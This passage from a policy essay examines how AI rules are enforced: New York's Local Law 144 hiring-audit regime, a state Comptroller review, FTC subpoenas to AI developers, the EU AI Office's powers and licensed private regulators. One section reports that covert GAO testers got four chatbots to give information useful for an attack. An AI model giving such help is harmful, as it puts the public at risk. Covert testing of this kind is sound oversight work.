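In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Even among the 267 advertising jobs in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

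The researchers could not call this mass disobedience, because the law covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could run identical software and only one would need an audit, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer that posts nothing might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be hiding a bad result, so outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

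Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its software. Another said it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour.

The published audits were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Under the law, the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish them, because rejected applicants could cite a bad ratio in a discrimination lawsuit.

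Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The main problem, though, was that no search could show why most employers had posted nothing. Only someone with the power to question them could have found out.

### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its first two years of enforcement. The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

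Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how employers posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one problem, so the figures do not show that half the companies broke the law.

The department had taken the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits. It was therefore checking only companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not learn anything about the hundreds that had posted no audits.

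Otherwise the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Even if the helpline worked perfectly, a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked them, let alone that the employer should have posted an audit.

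The department admitted that it had limited technical skill. It could ask the city's technology office for help, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department did not do so consistently when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

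The point about resources is fair, because a city agency can't investigate every employer in New York. The claim about evidence is much weaker. The department had found little partly because, like Microsoft's first reviewers, it had not looked in the right places.

The city also relies on self-reporting for its own software. City & State (2026) reports that a later review by the Comptroller raised concerns that New York depends on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, and that some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary.

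### Five things the city lacked or barely used

New York's experience, together with the earlier cases, suggests that a regulator needs five capacities.

1. **The power to demand records.** This must extend to companies that say the rules do not apply to them, or null compliance will continue. It should also reach developers. Most employers rent their hiring software and cannot see its training data, and Wright and colleagues point out that the city has no authority over developers based elsewhere.
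2. **Technical staff.** *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave many details to the auditor, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A regulator needs people who can tell whether the auditor chose well.
3. **Inspection without a complaint.** Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The department clearly could read public audits without waiting for a complaint. Whether it could make a silent employer answer questions is less certain.
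4. **A way to receive outside findings.** Journalists, researchers and watchdogs found most of the problems in the earlier cases. A regulator should log what they send, reply by a deadline and say publicly what it decided, which California's Attorney General has not done over GPT-5.3-Codex.
5. **Penalties that matter.** A fine should cost a company more than it gains by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance that nobody catches it.

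The fifth is the easiest to quantify. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. Microsoft, which employs people in New York, reported revenue of about $282 billion for the year to June 2025, or about $537,000 a minute.

Two other schemes allow much larger fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a permanent AI Safety Board that could impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

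| Law or bill | Maximum for one violation lasting a year | Time Microsoft takes to bring in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | $547,500 | One minute |
| SB 53 | $1 million | Two minutes |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | $91 million | Three hours |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | About $8.5 billion | Eleven days |

New York's fines could add up to more than $547,500, though even that might ruin a small employer. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one piece of software, one job advertisement or one applicant. If it means one applicant, an employer with thousands of applicants could owe far more.

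The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose the city inspected one employer in 100 each year and found half the breaches at those it inspected. An employer that broke the law all year would face an average fine of about $2,700. If its impact ratios were bad, it might well prefer that risk to publishing ratios that could be used against it in a lawsuit. Inspecting ten times as many employers would raise the average fine as much as making the fine ten times larger, and would also give the city a better idea of how many employers break the law.

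### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC, which brought the case against Evolv, has much stronger powers to demand records than New York's department has shown. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the inquiry that summer.

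Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

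The FTC can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew by asking for both marketing and internal records. No outsider could have made that comparison for Evolv until a university released the wrong file. The FTC also doesn't need a formal complaint to start, although here it acted when both companies faced public concern over the safety of their models.

The FTC's mandate is a poorer fit, because the agency can act against a developer that breaks its own safety framework only if the developer also misled or harmed consumers. Enforcement can also be slow and mild. The Evolv investigation ended without a fine or refunds and took 13 months, in which time a frontier developer might replace its main model several times.

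### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked AI companies' safeguards without asking them for any records. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026, its covert testers tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four gave them information that could help someone carry out an attack.

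A company can't prepare for an inspection it doesn't know about, and the inspector sees the same product as the public. Inspectors could test other AI systems this way too, without the developer's cooperation. They could send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age or sex or, with a school's permission, carry a test knife through its Evolv scanner.

Covert tests can prove that a safeguard sometimes fails, but testers must repeat them many times to learn how often it fails in ordinary use. The tests also don't show what happens inside a company, so they could not have uncovered what the Israeli military stored on Azure or whether OpenAI followed its framework when its own staff used GPT-5.3-Codex.

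GAO ran its tests in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November, so they may no longer have described the chatbots people were using by then. GAO also can't fine anyone, so its findings will change a company's behaviour only if the company, Congress or a regulator acts on them.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to having all five capacities. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

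The office began using these powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Mills dates the first letters to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright.

The Commission has also opened three channels for outside reports. Members of the public can complain about suspected breaches, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report the model's developer, and people who work with a developer can blow the whistle confidentially. In New York, by contrast, most test complaints never reached the right department.

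The EU's obvious weakness is staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, or roughly one for each company that received a letter. METR has six people embedded at Anthropic alone. At that level of coverage, the EU's whole unit could watch only six developers.

Powers to demand documents are also of limited use if the office doesn't know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion into Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The office's new powers had not yet taken effect, so how it learns of the next intrusion will be a fairer test.

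National authorities, not the AI Office, will supervise most hiring tools, exam-marking systems and welfare models, and many of them are behind schedule. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. The postponed rules give national authorities until December 2027 to prepare. If a country's authorities are not ready by then, employers there could declare their own compliance with as little fear of a check as employers in New York have had.

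### The case for a smaller regulator

Some people would prefer a regulator with few staff and limited powers, partly because of cost. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit, checking 30 frontier developers once would cost between $9 million and $18 million. The EU or the US government could afford that, but a city would struggle to do anything similar for thousands of employers and would have to rely on random samples.

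Regulators have a harder time getting expertise than money. People who can test the most advanced models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them than in government, and a government that hires them may take them from independent evaluators such as METR. But much of the work doesn't require that level of expertise. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies as the city, but more carefully, and found 17 potential problems where the city had found one. Regulators can also share specialists, as New York's department could have done with the technology office.

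The most serious objection is that politicians could misuse a powerful regulator. An agency that can demand any document or withdraw a model could punish a company for criticising the government, or spare one that supports it. The FTC's investigation shows why people worry about this. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, and Curi describes the subpoenas as one of several steps the administration has taken to show that it is being firm with AI companies. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the agency confirmed the inquiry a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. A company under investigation could reasonably wonder whether its standing with the president will affect the result, though none of this shows that the FTC is acting improperly.

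Keeping the agency small would not remove this danger, because the leaders of an agency that can afford only three inspections a year could still choose to inspect their enemies. It would be better to select companies for routine inspections at random, publish the reasons for any other inspection, let companies appeal to a court, and keep officials who negotiate with the industry out of investigations.

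Another way to save money is to leave the checking to the courts. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, a ban that Local Law 144 doesn't include. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants, but not to commission bias audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's courts may consider an employer's own tests for bias when judging a discrimination claim. That gives honest employers a reason to test, but a court can check only after somebody suspects discrimination and sues.

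### Licensing private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a system of "regulatory markets", in which governments license private companies to do much of the regulating. It would work in four steps.

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those results.
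3. Each AI company must choose a licensed regulator, pay it and obey its rules.
4. The government checks the private regulators and takes away the licences of those that fail.

The EU's notified bodies are a partial precedent for licensed private regulators, since developers can usually choose among them too. But notified bodies assess products against public requirements, while a licensed private regulator would write its own detailed rules.

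Using private regulators would address some of the objections to a large public agency. They could match the salaries that AI companies pay and rewrite their rules faster than a legislature could. Competition would reward those that found cheaper ways to get the same results. Ministers would also have less direct control over which companies were inspected.

AI companies could shop for the most lenient private regulator. When the polluting factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors failed to report most breaches. The threat of losing its licence could deter a private regulator from being lenient, but only if the government can detect leniency, for which it needs records, technical staff and inspections of its own. It would need fewer of these than if it regulated the companies itself, because it could recheck a random sample of each regulator's work, as the independent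 engineers did in Gujarat.

The system also depends on results that the government can measure. For hiring software, the government could set a minimum impact ratio and error limits, then compare private regulators by how well their clients met them. It has no comparable measure for the risk that a frontier model causes a catastrophe, so a lenient regulator would look as successful as a strict one until a catastrophe occurred.

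There are also very few frontier developers. If three private regulators shared six of them, each would depend on about two clients and have a strong reason not to upset either. Hiring software is a more promising place to try private regulation, as it is for random assignment of auditors. Even there, the government would probably have to assign regulators to companies rather than let companies choose, which would remove much of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators better than public ones.
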